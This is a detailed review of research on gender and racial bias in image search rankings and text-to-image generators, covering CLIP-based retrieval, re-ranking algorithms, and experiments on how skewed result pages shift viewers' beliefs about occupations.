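Google may have changed its rankings since researchers collected these results. Rohrbach and colleagues published in May 2026 but ran their searches in August 2023 and March 2024, and the large occupational audits are older.

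Image generators differ from the actual workforce much more than the search results in any of these audits. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) tested four versions of Stable Diffusion on 20 occupations. Women's share of the people pictured was, on average, 20 to 31 percentage points below their share of the US workforce, depending on the version. Women are 48% of scientists in the employment figures, but they were only 1% to 18% of the scientists in the generated images.

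## How image rankings become skewed and what has been done to correct them

An image search engine collects pictures, links them to words, scores them against a query and ranks them. Each stage can put women or people of colour at a disadvantage. Search companies don't publish how they rank pictures, so most evidence about the individual stages comes from public photo collections and public models that do a similar job.

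### The pictures on offer and the words around them

A search engine can return only what people have published. Picture agencies choose the models for stock photographs, newspapers photograph people who are already prominent, and bloggers may reuse pictures from earlier search results, which would pass on any skew in those results. *Has CEO Gender Bias Really Been Fixed?* (Feng and Shah, 2022) cites a 2020 comparison of four professions, in which pictures were most likely to challenge gender stereotypes on platforms where users created and selected the content.

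An unbalanced supply can skew the results even when the scoring ignores gender. Kong, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Test-Time Bias for Fair Image Retrieval*, showed this with the pictures that Kay and colleagues had collected for 45 occupations. They put pictures from all the occupations into one pool and ranked them for each occupation with CLIP, a joint image-text embedding that OpenAI released in 2021. After they removed the numbers in CLIP's vectors that carry the most information about gender, a picture's score had little relationship with the gender of the person in it. Yet the top 100 for most occupations still had a gap equivalent to about 70 pictures of one gender and 30 of the other, usually with men in the majority. Kong and colleagues put this down to the same imbalance in the pool. (They also give the pool's ratio of men to women as 61 to 49, which is much less lopsided,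 so the pool may not explain all of it.)

The words around a picture can also introduce a skew, because people tend to mention gender or race when they find it unexpected. Linguists call the form without the extra marker "unmarked", such as *lion* compared with *lioness*. Wolfe and Caliskan (2022), in *American == White in Multimodal Language-and-Image AI*, found the same pattern in BLIP, a model that generates image captions. For standardised portraits of Americans, BLIP's captions never included the race of a White person, but included race for up to 36% of Asian people and up to 18% of Black people. BLIP presumably learned this pattern from captions that people wrote. If a search engine scores "Asian doctor" as a slightly worse match for *doctor* than plain "doctor", such captions would push Asian doctors down the page. It is unknown whether Google's ranking works that way.

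Clicks could then widen any gap. Feng and Shah cite estimates that more than 90% of Google users never go past the first page, and that the first three items in Amazon's results receive 64% of the clicks. If an engine treated clicks as a sign of relevance without correcting for position, a picture near the top would stay there partly because it was already there. Users who prefer stereotypical pictures would add to the effect. This is plausible, but measuring it would require the companies' click records and the weight their rankings give to clicks. In comments to the University of Washington, Feng speculated that search engines "may be more interested in getting their users to engage".

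### How CLIP matches pictures with words

OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million pictures and their accompanying text, which it collected from the internet. Training moves each picture's vector closer to its own caption's vector and away from those of the other captions in the same batch. Tests of CLIP show how ranking pictures by cosine similarity can produce skewed results, but they do not measure how skewed Google's own ranking is.

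Wang, Liu and Wang (2021), in *Are Gender-Neutral Queries Really Gender-Neutral?*, tested it on MS-COCO and Flickr30K, two collections of everyday photographs with captions written by people. They turned the captions into neutral queries, so that "a man with a red helmet on a small moped" became "a person with a red helmet on a small moped". For each query they counted the pictures of men and of women in the top ten and calculated

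$$\Delta=\frac{N_{\text{men}}-N_{\text{women}}}{N_{\text{men}}+N_{\text{women}}}$$

Pictures that showed both genders, or neither, didn't count. The average was 0.26 on one version of MS-COCO, equivalent to about 63% men, and 0.36 on Flickr30K, equivalent to about 68% men. For "a person is cooking", two of the top ten pictures showed women.

These figures reflect both the model's bias and the supply of pictures. If a collection contains more men than women, even a perfect search program would return more men, especially since the queries came from captions of those same pictures. Wang, Liu and Wang also ran a test less affected by this problem. Using the 2013 Google pictures, they compared CLIP's average scores for men and women in the same occupation. The typical gap was 0.011, in either direction. This small gap can change the order when many pictures have nearly the same score. It may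 also reflect other differences between the pictures, since a sexualised caricature of a construction worker should score lower than a photograph of someone on a building site.

### Is White the default?

The most quoted result on race is from *Markedness in Visual Semantic AI* (Wolfe and Caliskan, 2022). The study gave CLIP faces from FairFace, a collection with similar numbers of people from seven racial or ethnic groups, and had it choose between "a photo of a person" and labels that named a race. CLIP chose "person" for 47.9% of White people and for at most 5.0% of Black, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Indian and Latino people. When the alternatives named a gender, it chose "person" for 26.7% of men and 15.2% of women. *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024) compared "a photo of a person" with "a photo of a white person" on three sets of White faces, and CLIP chose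 the label that didn't mention race for 51%, 54% and 33% of them.

It is tempting to conclude that a search for *person* with CLIP would favour White faces. But these researchers kept the picture fixed and compared labels, whereas a search engine keeps the query fixed and compares pictures. Some invented similarities show the difference:

| | "a person" | The person's race named |
|---|---|---|
| Picture of a White man | 0.27 | 0.26 |
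| Picture of a Black man | 0.27 | 0.29 |

CLIP could label a picture of a White man "a person" and a picture of a Black man "a Black person", yet rank them equally in a search for *person*. Something like this seems to happen in practice. Wolfe, Banaji and Caliskan (2022) blended photographs of Black men into photographs of White men in steps of 5%. The images' average similarity to the "person" label hardly changed, while their similarity to the "Black" label changed with the blend. The labelling results are good evidence that CLIP treats White as the default race, but weak evidence that it ranks White people higher for neutral queries.

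In their test of American identity, Wolfe and Caliskan used CLIP to rank portraits by how closely they matched "a photo of someone who lives in the state of" each US state. The racial mix of the top results followed census figures fairly well, with an *R*² of up to 0.74, but tended to overestimate the non-White population. This may be because psychologists assembled the pool of portraits for research on race, not to match the population.

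The stereotype was much clearer for the word *American* than for *person*. Asked whether the person in a portrait was an American, BLIP answered yes for 97% of White people, 68% of Black people, 61% of Latino people and 3% of Asian people. CLIP also associated White people more strongly than Asian people with words such as *we* and *ourselves*. The bias therefore depends heavily on the query, since a model can apply *person* almost equally across races and still associate *American* with White people.

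Other loaded words cause similar problems. In *Evaluating CLIP* (2021), researchers added labels such as "thief" and "suspicious person" to a list of ordinary ones, and CLIP assigned crime-related labels to 16.5% of the images of men and 9.8% of the images of women. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) describes an experiment in which CLIP associated pictures of professional women with sexual descriptions more strongly than it did pictures of professional men. This association can affect searches that contain no sexual words, because the same vectors determine which pictures of a female professional count as typical.

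### Correcting the scores

One remedy is to remove information about gender from the vectors, much as researchers have done with word embeddings. Wang, Liu and Wang worked out how strongly each number in CLIP's picture vectors is related to gender, then dropped the 100 most strongly related numbers, out of about 500, from both the picture and the text vectors. On Flickr30K, this lowered Δ from 0.36 to 0.30. Recall, the share of queries for which the correct picture appeared in the top ten, fell from 93.6% to 91.3%.

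The drawback is modest, but so is the benefit, since the equivalent share of men fell only from about 68% to 65%. Dropping more numbers doesn't solve the problem. On MS-COCO, recall fell from 86% to 34% when the researchers dropped 400 numbers instead of 100. Kong and colleagues' experiment suggests why this approach has limited effect. Once the scores no longer depend on gender, the results still resemble the pool in gender balance, and further deletions only make the matching worse.

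### Re-ranking, with ten pictures

Re-ranking leaves the model alone and changes the order of its results. Feng and Shah propose an algorithm that they call fairness-greedy. It needs a gender label for each picture and a target, such as women's share of the workforce. It works like this:

1. Keep the top picture where it is.
2. Work out the share of women among the pictures placed so far.
3. If that share is below the target, take the highest-ranked woman left in the original list. If it is above the target, take the highest-ranked man.
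4. Repeat until no pictures are left.

Suppose the target is 30% women, and a search returns ten pictures, A to J, of which G, I and J show women:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A | B | C | D | E | F | **G** | H | **I** | **J** |
| Re-ranked | A | **G** | B | C | **I** | D | E | **J** | F | H |

After A, the share of women is zero, so the algorithm moves G up to second place. Women are then half of the pictures ranked so far, so B and C come next. The share is now a quarter, just below the target, so the algorithm places picture I fifth. The results still contain the same ten pictures, but the top five now include two women instead of none.

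Suppose A has a relevance score of 0.90 and scores fall by 0.02 at each place in the original order, down to 0.72 for J. Re-ranking then lowers the average for the top five from 0.86 to 0.832, or about 3%. If scores fell by 0.06 at each place, the average would drop from 0.78 to 0.696, or 11%. Re-ranking therefore reduces relevance only slightly when many pictures suit the query about equally well, but much more when the women further down the list are there because their pictures don't show the job.

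Reordering also cannot make a page of ten pictures match a share as small as 2%. If women made up 2% of an occupation and the top picture showed a man, the algorithm would put a woman second and then no others for about 50 places. A user who saw only the first ten pictures would see 10% women.

Feng and Shah measured bias by comparing the target shares *T* with the shares $P_k$ among the first *k* pictures, for every *k* up to the length of the list:

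$$d=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\ \sum_{x}T_x\log\frac{T_x}{P_{k,x}}$$

The inner sum runs over the two genders and is zero when the shares match. (It is infinite when one gender is missing, as happens at *k* = 1, so the researchers presumably added a small number to each share.) They also tried two algorithms that swap pictures at random, one of which protects the most relevant pictures from being moved. These are results for Google, with the random methods at their strongest settings:

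| Query | Original | Random swaps | Random swaps, protecting relevance | Fairness-greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| biologist United States | 0.138 | 0.071 | 0.114 | 0.018 |
| CEO United States | 0.172 | 0.144 | 0.160 | 0.021 |
| nurse United States | 0.115 | 0.128 | 0.124 | 0.066 |
| truck driver United States | 0.056 | 0.088 | 0.087 | 0.007 |

The university's summary of the study describes all three algorithms as successful for "CEO United States", which overstates how well the random ones did. Shuffling breaks up a block of men at the top, but it doesn't detect whether women were too rare there to begin with. Fairness-greedy predictably did far better, because it ranks images to meet the same target that the measure uses. Feng and Shah didn't measure how much any of the methods reduced relevance.

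Kong and colleagues used a method that aims for equal shares of men and women. Their program predicts the gender of the person in each picture, then repeatedly selects the best-matching man and the best-matching woman as a pair. A picture with no identifiable gender is included if it scores higher than the next pair's average. On the 2013 occupation pictures, the average gap between the two genders fell from 62% of the page to between 6% and 14%, depending on how the program predicted gender. Recall fell from 58.3% to between 46.1% and 50.3%.

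Some of that loss was unavoidable because Kong and colleagues counted a picture as relevant only if Google had returned it for that occupation. If Google had returned 90 men and 10 women, a page with 50 of each could contain at most 60 relevant pictures, and the other 40 would have to be women from other occupations. An engine searching the whole web would have more pictures of women in that job to choose from, so the loss should be smaller. On Flickr30K, the loss was mostly at the top of the ranking. The correct picture came first for 41.2% of queries, down from 67.2%, while recall in the top ten fell only from 93.6% to 92.6%.

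*Fairness in Image Search* (Dash, 2023) proposes a re-ranker that directly balances relevance and gender fairness, which at least makes the trade-off explicit. Labelling mistakes like those in Pew's audit can also affect all of these methods.

### "CEO" and "CEO United States"

Researchers have little evidence of what search companies have changed. According to the University of Washington, Google claimed to have fixed the shortage of women that Kay and colleagues had reported. Feng and Shah found that results for *CEO* matched the workforce, so the results had changed since Pew's 2018 audit. The cause could have been a change in Google's ranking, in the pictures on the web, or in both.

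They then added a country to the query. On Google and Bing, "CEO United States" returned almost only men and "CEO UK" returned only men. In a larger test, they searched for ten occupations with and without "United States" on Google, Baidu from China, Naver from South Korea and Yandex from Russia, and collected more than 18,000 pictures. Software labelled the faces, and crowd workers did the labelling for queries where it found too few. Adding "United States" changed the share of women on all four engines, especially in the top 50 pictures, but the size and direction of the change depended on the occupation and the engine. Even *CEO* and *chief executive officer* gave noticeably different results.

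Feng and Shah conclude that the engines had patched individual queries without fixing the underlying problem, an approach Shah compared to whack-a-mole. This explanation fits the results for *CEO* on Google, but the experiment can't confirm it. "CEO United States" may bring up news photographs of people who run large American companies, nearly all of them men, while *CEO* brings up more stock photographs. The results would then differ even if nobody had patched anything. The results from Baidu, Naver and Yandex also count against the explanation, because those engines were just as sensitive to the extra words and the study gives no evidence that they had ever corrected these queries.

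Under either explanation, an auditor who checks only the famous query learns little about the others, and a company can improve its score on a known test without changing much else.

### What to aim for

Correcting a skewed ranking requires a target for who should appear in the results. Feng and Shah use the makeup of the workforce, which anyone can check. People who search for an occupation may want to learn what its members are like, and results that match the workforce won't mislead them about that. But this target doesn't work for a search like "a person is cooking", because there are no employment statistics for it.

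Kong and colleagues prefer equal shares. They worry that a page showing only male bus drivers suggests that only men can do the job. They also object to matching the proportions in a collection of pictures, because whoever assembled it may have introduced a bias. This is a good argument against using the web as the target, but a weaker one against using workforce statistics. They acknowledge that equal shares can disadvantage people who supply pictures, since two equally relevant photographs can be treated differently because of who is in them.

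The user's request should come before either target. Wang, Liu and Wang apply their corrections to neutral queries and expect a search that names a gender to return that gender. Kong and colleagues' method doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of query, so if an engine applied it to *male doctor*, half the people on the page would be women. A company can also let users be more specific, as Pinterest does by letting them narrow some searches by skin tone. This helps users who know what they want and are willing to ask for it, but the company still has to choose a default ranking for everyone else.

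### When the picture is made to order

People can now ask an image generator for a picture instead of searching for one. A generator isn't limited to existing photographs, so its developer has more freedom to choose who appears and more opportunity to get it wrong. In February 2024, Google suspended Gemini's ability to make pictures of people after it produced pictures of racially diverse German soldiers from the Second World War. Google explained that it had tuned Gemini to show a range of people and had failed to allow for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The tuning might have been reasonable for a general request such as "a nurse", but in this case it overrode what the user had asked for.

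Two years later, Balestrio (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, tested Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 with four prompts that specify almost nothing. Each model made 400 photorealistic pictures for each prompt, and software classified the faces. The table gives the percentage it classified as men:

| Prompt | GPT Image 1.5 | Gemini Flash 2.5 Image |
|---|---|---|
| a human being | 99.2% | 13.5% |
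| a person | 63.7% | 1.0% |
| an individual | 92.0% | 10.2% |
| someone | 27.5% | 0.5% |

Overall, 70.6% of the people in GPT's images were men, while 93.7% of those in Gemini's were women. Averaging the two models would give 38.5% men, which looks more balanced than either result. GPT's share of men swung from 99.2% to 27.5% between prompts that mean nearly the same thing, so it is hard to defend as a view of what people look like. The models' designers may not have intended these results. Some systems also rewrite a user's prompt before making the picture, and *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026) investigates this step as a separate source of bias.

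The software classified 96.9% of the people in GPT's images and 95.9% of those in Gemini's as White. Gemini's figure is less certain, because a separate measurement of skin colour put its averages at 4.2 to 5.1 on the ten-point Monk scale, compared with about 3.5 for GPT. Balestrio suggests that blush and warm make-up on the women may have affected the measurements. The software may also have classified some people as White whom human viewers would not. Even so, neither model came close to producing the range of people that "a human being" covers.

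Corrected generators can have the same weakness as the *CEO* results. In *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search*, Plitsis, Bouritsas and colleagues (2026) had a language model write natural-sounding prompts that didn't mention gender, while classifiers steered it towards wording that produced mostly men or mostly women. They tried this on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and two versions that other researchers had debiased. One debiased version produced 49% men on ordinary occupation prompts but 76% on the prompts the search found. The other went from 31% to 67%, so it had overcorrected on the ordinary prompts and still produced mostly men on the others. The search looks for bad cases, so these figures don't describe typical use, but the details that caused them can be as ordinary as a scientist's "intense focus".

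Counting men and women can't detect bias when the user has already specified the gender. *Strike a POSE* (Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared how image generators portray them. For 20 occupations, the study used four open generators to make pairs of pictures from the same random starting point, with prompts that differed only in the word *man* or *woman*. The men were more often doing the job, and the women were more often idle or posing for the camera. The generator PixArt-Σ showed the man at work more often than the woman in 18 of the 20 occupations. Women also looked younger in 79 of the 80 combinations of occupation and generator. The difference in posture appeared only when the prompt named an occupation, so it isn't just how these generators draw women in general.

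These generators start with random noise and turn it into a picture over a few dozen steps, settling the layout in roughly the first 10% to 20% of them. The researchers' correction therefore averages what the model would do for *man* and for *woman* during the early steps, then switches to the gender the user requested. This removed 58% to 72% of the occupation-specific differences in posture, activity and objects, and at least 95% of the pictures still showed the requested gender.

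A single stereotype score can be misleading. On one generator, an older method called Fair Diffusion brought the overall score close to zero even though differences specific to occupations grew by 29%. It had reversed some stereotypes, so positive and negative differences cancelled out in the overall score. The new method avoids this problem but has less effect on features that form later in the generation process. Differences in expression and clothing fell by only 13% to 28%, and the age gap by 29% to 40%, so the images now show women doing the work but still make them younger than the men.

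## What skewed image results do to the people who see them

Image results that show too few women in a job might change what people believe about the job, whether they can picture themselves doing it, or whom they would hire for it. Researchers usually test this by showing people results with a known share of women and then asking them questions. The effects are mostly in the expected direction, but their size varies widely, partly because of how researchers ask the questions.

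### People prefer pages that fit the job

Kay and colleagues ran two such experiments in 2015. For the first, they made artificial result pages of eight pictures each by re-ordering Google's results. Each occupation had up to seven versions, including all men, all women, equal numbers of each, and a mix that matched the gender ratio of the workforce. They used a skewed version only if they could also make one with the genders reversed, so that a picture of a man or a woman would have the same one-in-eight chance of being chosen if gender made no difference. Mechanical Turk workers saw one version for each occupation, chose a picture to illustrate the job in an imaginary business presentation, and rated from 1 to 5 how well the page matched the search term.

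Participants more often chose pictures of the occupation's majority gender, and male and female participants did so about equally. The researchers accounted for how competent, attractive or weird other raters had found each picture, so the sexualised pictures of construction workers don't explain the result. By their coefficients, the odds of participants choosing a picture of a man were about twice as high for a job that was 90% male as for one that was 10% male.

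The ratings followed the same pattern. In an occupation where 10% of the workers are women, replacing eight men with eight women lowered the odds of a higher rating by about 80%. In an evenly split occupation, the same replacement made no significant difference.

Kay and colleagues call this stereotype exaggeration, but participants may just have wanted accurate results. A page of eight women is a poor match for a job that is 90% male. Participants would show a preference for exaggeration only if they preferred a page of eight men to one with seven men and one woman. The researchers assumed that ratings change steadily with the share of women, so their model can't separate the two preferences. Either way, a company that re-ranks its results towards equal shares should expect some users to rate them lower, at least at first.

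Some people may also be slow to notice a skew. In 2018, Otterbacher, Checco, Demartini and Clough tested how crowd workers in three countries perceived gender bias in image results, because raising users' awareness is one possible remedy. *Representativeness and face-ism*, a later study of image search, cites evidence that people with sexist attitudes are less likely to recognise gender-biased results. If so, relying on users to spot bias would work worst for those most inclined to accept it.

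### How far one page moves an estimate

The second experiment by Kay and colleagues tested beliefs. Participants estimated the percentage of women in various jobs, alongside questions about education, growth and prestige that disguised the purpose. Their estimates were good, with the true figures explaining 72% of the variation. Two weeks later they looked at an artificial page for the same job, did the picture-choosing task again, and gave a new estimate on the next screen. The fitted equation was

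$$\text{new estimate}=0.074+0.803\times\text{first estimate}+0.070\times\text{share of women on the page}$$

Suppose someone first answered 30%. The equation predicts a second answer of 31.5% after a page with only men and 38.5% after a page with only women. (Even the lower figure is above 30%, because low and high answers tend to drift towards the middle when people answer again.)

The paper describes this as an average shift of about 7%, a figure that *Representativeness and face-ism* repeats. Seven percentage points is the difference in viewers' estimates between a page with no women and a page with only women. Real pages rarely misrepresent an occupation by that much. In the 2013 results for *CEO*, women's share was 16 points below their share of the occupation. By this equation, correcting the page would have raised the average viewer's estimate by about one point. The coefficient is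 imprecise, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.02 to 0.12.

The two-week gap between the first estimate and the pictures was sensible because it made people less likely to remember and repeat their first answer. But participants gave the new estimate straight after seeing the pictures, so the experiment doesn't show that the change lasted even until the next day.

### Feeling out of place

Search results can affect how people feel about an occupation without changing their estimates of who works in it. In the second study of *An Image of Society*, Metaxa and colleagues showed people search results with different proportions of women and people of colour, then measured their impressions of the occupation and their sense of belonging in it. Both proportions affected their responses, as did their own gender and race. In *Danaë Metaxa* (2021), a profile published by Stanford's AI institute, HAI,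 Metaxa says that women and people of colour were more likely to feel alienated when people like them were under-represented.

Skewed image results can discourage people even without giving them a wrong estimate of who does a job. A woman may already know that most engineers are men and still take a page of male engineers as a sign that she wouldn't fit in. An average over all viewers could hide this reaction. The reaction also complicates the case for making image results match the workforce, because an accurate page for a mostly male job still contains few women.

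Metaxa had earlier found that the look of a web page could affect whether women felt they belonged in a computer science class, expected to succeed there or wanted to take the subject. This makes it more believable that photographs have an effect too. But a survey about belonging can't show whether such feelings change what people go on to study or apply for.

### Hiring a peruker

In *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022) tried to link a society's gender inequality to its search results, and those results to their effects on the people who see them. For an initial audit, they searched Google for the word for *person* in each country's main language, using connections that appeared to come from that country. The more unequal a country was on the World Economic Forum's gender gap index, the larger the share of men in the top 100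 pictures. The correlation was 0.47 across 37 countries in August 2021 and 0.50 across 52 countries three months later, so the index accounted for about a quarter of the variation in that share. The audit can't separate the effect of inequality from that of other differences between countries.

For the experiments, the researchers copied the most extreme results. About 90% of the people pictured were men in Hungary and Turkey, compared with about half in Iceland and Finland. The researchers made pages with these proportions for four trades that few Americans know: *chandler*, *draper*, *peruker* (wigmaker) and *lapidary*. Each of 130 Americans saw a mostly male page for some trades and a balanced page for others. They said whether a man or a woman was more likely to do the job, then which was more likely to get hired, and finally chose between a man and a woman from their photographs.

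| Page shown | Woman more likely to do the job | Woman more likely to get hired | Chose the woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% men | 31% | 27% | 39% |
| 50% men | 58% | 56% | 64% |

The first column of percentages comes directly from the paper, and the other two follow from its test statistics. Before seeing any pictures, participants mostly expected a man in every trade. The balanced page reversed that expectation, while the mostly male page barely changed it.

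The differences of 25 to 29 points are far larger than any in the 2015 experiment, though the page changed less. Much of this contrast is probably due to the questions. Participants had to answer "a man" or "a woman", so even a small change in someone's estimate, such as from 45% to 55% of lapidaries being women, could reverse the answer. Participants also had almost no other information about the jobs, because Vlasceanu and Amodio chose obscure trades to study how people form a first idea of a job. That design isolates the mechanism well, but it is a poor guide to how a page of nurses affects people who have met nurses.

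The hiring choices are also hard to interpret. After seeing a balanced page, participants chose the woman clearly more than half the time. They may have guessed what the study was about, or they may favour women in hypothetical choices when nothing sways them towards the man. The researchers estimate that about two-thirds of the effect on hiring came from changes in participants' idea of who typically does the job. But participants had stated that idea just before choosing, and some may have wanted their choice to be consistent with it.

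Two further experiments, with 137 and 128 people, compared the mostly male page with one showing 70% women, the proportion found in Belgium. Answers moved towards women when people saw the mostly female page. In the 128-person experiment, which included the hiring task, participants were about 33 points more likely to choose the woman.

### A larger test with politicians

Rohrbach and colleagues, whose 2026 audit covered parliaments, modelled their own experiments on this study. It is a replication with a different subject, and a useful one, because parliaments are real institutions about which people already have some beliefs. In the first experiment, 304 Americans and 303 Britons estimated women's share of politicians before and after seeing a page of Google results. Half of the pages were balanced and half showed mostly men. Rohrbach, Makhortykh and Sydorova, in the *Supplemental Materials*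 to the article, give a regression from which one can work out how the average estimate changed:

| Page shown | Change in US estimates | Change in UK estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | +3.2 points | +3.9 points |
| Mostly men | −7.8 points | −7.7 points |

The two groups started with almost identical estimates but ended up 10 to 12 points apart. The countries' results agree closely, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

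The typical participant finished the survey in under five minutes. People who answer a question, see a page of pictures and then get the same question again have good reason to suspect that the pictures are relevant. Kay and colleagues reduced this problem with their two-week gap, and they found a smaller effect from a larger change in the pictures. People may also know less about who sits in parliament than about who works as a nurse.

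The second experiment added race. Nearly 800 Americans saw pages that were balanced or that showed too few women, too few non-white politicians, or too few of both. Rohrbach and colleagues report that the more extreme pages led people to underestimate the share of women or non-white politicians by about ten points. This is evidence that racial skew affects beliefs in much the same way as gender skew, which most of the other experiments tested alone.

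The researchers also argue that such mistakes make voters think women and non-white candidates are less likely to win, and feel that their own voices matter less. This step is weaker because they randomly assigned the pages, but not the beliefs that people formed from them. Someone who is generally pessimistic about politics might both underestimate women's share of seats and doubt that a woman could win. According to the supplement, the researchers had planned to test the pages' direct effects on these two attitudes, but the article leaves those effects out.

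The results also come from pages more skewed than Google's usual ones. *Finding the white male*, a 2024 preprint by Rohrbach, Makhortykh and Sydorova, says in its summary that search engines under-represent and misrepresent women and non-white politicians. The published version says that results for women match the make-up of parliaments on average, and presents the experiments as a test of "more extreme cases".

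### Searching for pictures or for text

In the 2024 study by Guilbeault and colleagues, a representative sample of 423 Americans used Google themselves instead of looking at prepared pages. Each person in one group searched Google Images for 22 occupations from a list of 54 and uploaded a picture for each. Another group searched Google News and uploaded written descriptions. A control group looked up things like apples and guitars. After each upload, participants rated which gender they associated with an occupation, from −1 for female to 1 for male.

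The pictures people uploaded were more gendered than the texts by 0.42 on average, but the ratings differed much less. Ratings in the image group were on average 0.06 further from neutral, or 3% of the two-unit scale, than those in the text and control groups, which were practically identical. The paper's example, *model*, scored −0.32 in the text group and −0.62 in the image group, a difference five times the average.

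The main measure captures how strongly people associate a job with one gender, regardless of which gender it is. A stronger association between nursing and women counts the same as a stronger association between engineering and men. The results show that image searches made people's associations more lopsided, which could happen even if the pictures contained equal numbers of men and women overall. They don't show that people became less accurate about who does the jobs.

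Guilbeault and colleagues also argue that a picture is more persuasive than a text that specifies gender just as clearly. Participants who uploaded gendered pictures gave ratings 0.41 from neutral, compared with 0.35 for those who uploaded gendered texts about the same occupations. This fits the theory, but participants chose what to upload. Someone with a strong stereotype of nurses may choose a picture that fits it, in which case the rating reflects a belief the person already held.

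At the end, everyone took an Implicit Association Test on the stereotype that links men with science and women with the liberal arts. All the groups showed this bias. The image group scored 0.11 higher than the control group (*p* = 0.005), but only 0.05 higher than the text group, a difference that was not significant (*p* = 0.09). This is some evidence that searching for pictures of workers strengthens the bias, but little evidence that pictures strengthen it more than text does.

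Psychologists disagree about how reliable this test is, and the researchers treat the implicit results as suggestive. They had run an earlier study with nearly the same design but no control group. The ratings were consistent between the two studies, but the implicit scores were less stable, which is a good reason to give the 0.06 more weight than the 0.11.

The researchers repeated the implicit test three days later, and only the image group still scored significantly higher than the control group. They take this as a sign of "enduring effects". This is the most direct evidence of persistence in any of these experiments, but it is weak because it relies on their less stable measure, and a significant result for one group but not another doesn't show that the two groups differ. Three days is also a short time for testing whether a change in beliefs about who becomes an engineer lasts.

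### What pictures add to beliefs about age

The 2025 study by Guilbeault and colleagues used a similar design with 459 Americans to test whether pictures make people think of working women as younger. The image group uploaded a picture for each occupation, labelled the person's gender and estimated the average age of people in the job. The control group made the same estimates after searching for unrelated things.

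People who uploaded a picture of a woman gave ages 1.75 years below the control group's average for the occupation, and people who uploaded a picture of a man gave ages 0.64 years above it, a gap of about 2.4 years. The paper also reports the gap as 5.46 years, which is hard to reconcile with those two figures. In a regression that accounts for the occupation and the participant, the gap is about 3.0 years.

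Most of the gap was also present in the control group, which saw no pictures of workers. Those participants gave ages 2.15 years lower when they thought of a job as female. The gap in the image group was 0.84 years larger (*p* = 0.007), which is probably the best estimate of what the search added. But participants picked their own pictures, so someone who imagined a young woman in the job might have looked for a picture of one.

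The abstract says that image searches also amplify bias in hiring preferences. The main evidence is that, across occupations, the more strongly control participants associated a job with men, the older their ideal age for a new employee (*r* = 0.58). When the researchers used the gender mix of the image group's uploads instead, the correlation was 0.45. But control participants hadn't searched for pictures of workers, so their preferences aren't evidence of what such a search does. Other differences between the occupations could also contribute to the correlation. If the list was the same as in 2024, it included *art student*, *professional dancer* and *fashion model* as well as *professor* and *chief executive officer*, and people could reasonably give different ideal ages for those without thinking about gender. The researchers report that the results also hold for ratings of how employable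 people seemed.

### Whether small effects add up

These experiments measured only people's answers to questions, not whether they applied for a job, hired a real person or voted. The larger effects came from forced choices, unfamiliar trades and questions asked twice within minutes. The effects were small when people did their own searches or when two weeks separated their answers. It seems safe to say that a page of pictures can change people's immediate answers, since several teams have found this with different designs, but how much it affects their beliefs in ordinary life is much less certain.

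Researchers often point out that people see skewed image results repeatedly. Kay and colleagues appeal to cultivation theory, which comes from television research, and Vlasceanu and Amodio suggest that many exposures may have a cumulative effect. This is reasonable, but whether the effects accumulate depends on how quickly each one fades.

A simple model makes the point. Let *g* be the gap between the share of women on a page and the share a person would otherwise believe. Suppose each page moves the person 7% of the remaining distance, roughly as in the 2015 experiment, and a fraction *r* of the total shift survives until the next page. Then the shift *a* grows according to

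$$a_{n+1}=0.93\,r\,a_n+0.07\,g$$

If nothing fades, *r* is 1, and ten pages close about half the gap. If half the shift fades between pages, the total shift levels off at about 13% of the gap, however many pages the person sees. The gap for the 2013 *CEO* results was 16 points, so the error would be about 8 points after ten searches and still growing if nothing faded, but would never get much above 2 points if half the shift faded between pages. None of these experiments measured *r* for beliefs about an occupation.

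If years of skewed pictures had fully shaped people's beliefs, their estimates of the workforce should resemble the search results more than the actual workforce. Kay and colleagues found that estimates followed the actual workforce closely, but so did most of the search results, so it is hard to tell whether people's beliefs reflect the images or the workforce itself.

People may also see skewed images through search less often than the argument assumes. Open-ended searches for people made up under 3% of the different queries that Gleason and colleagues recorded. But people can see a picture from a search page without searching for it. For example, someone preparing a presentation might look up an occupation, choose a picture that fits the stereotype, as participants in a 2015 study tended to do, and show it to an audience.
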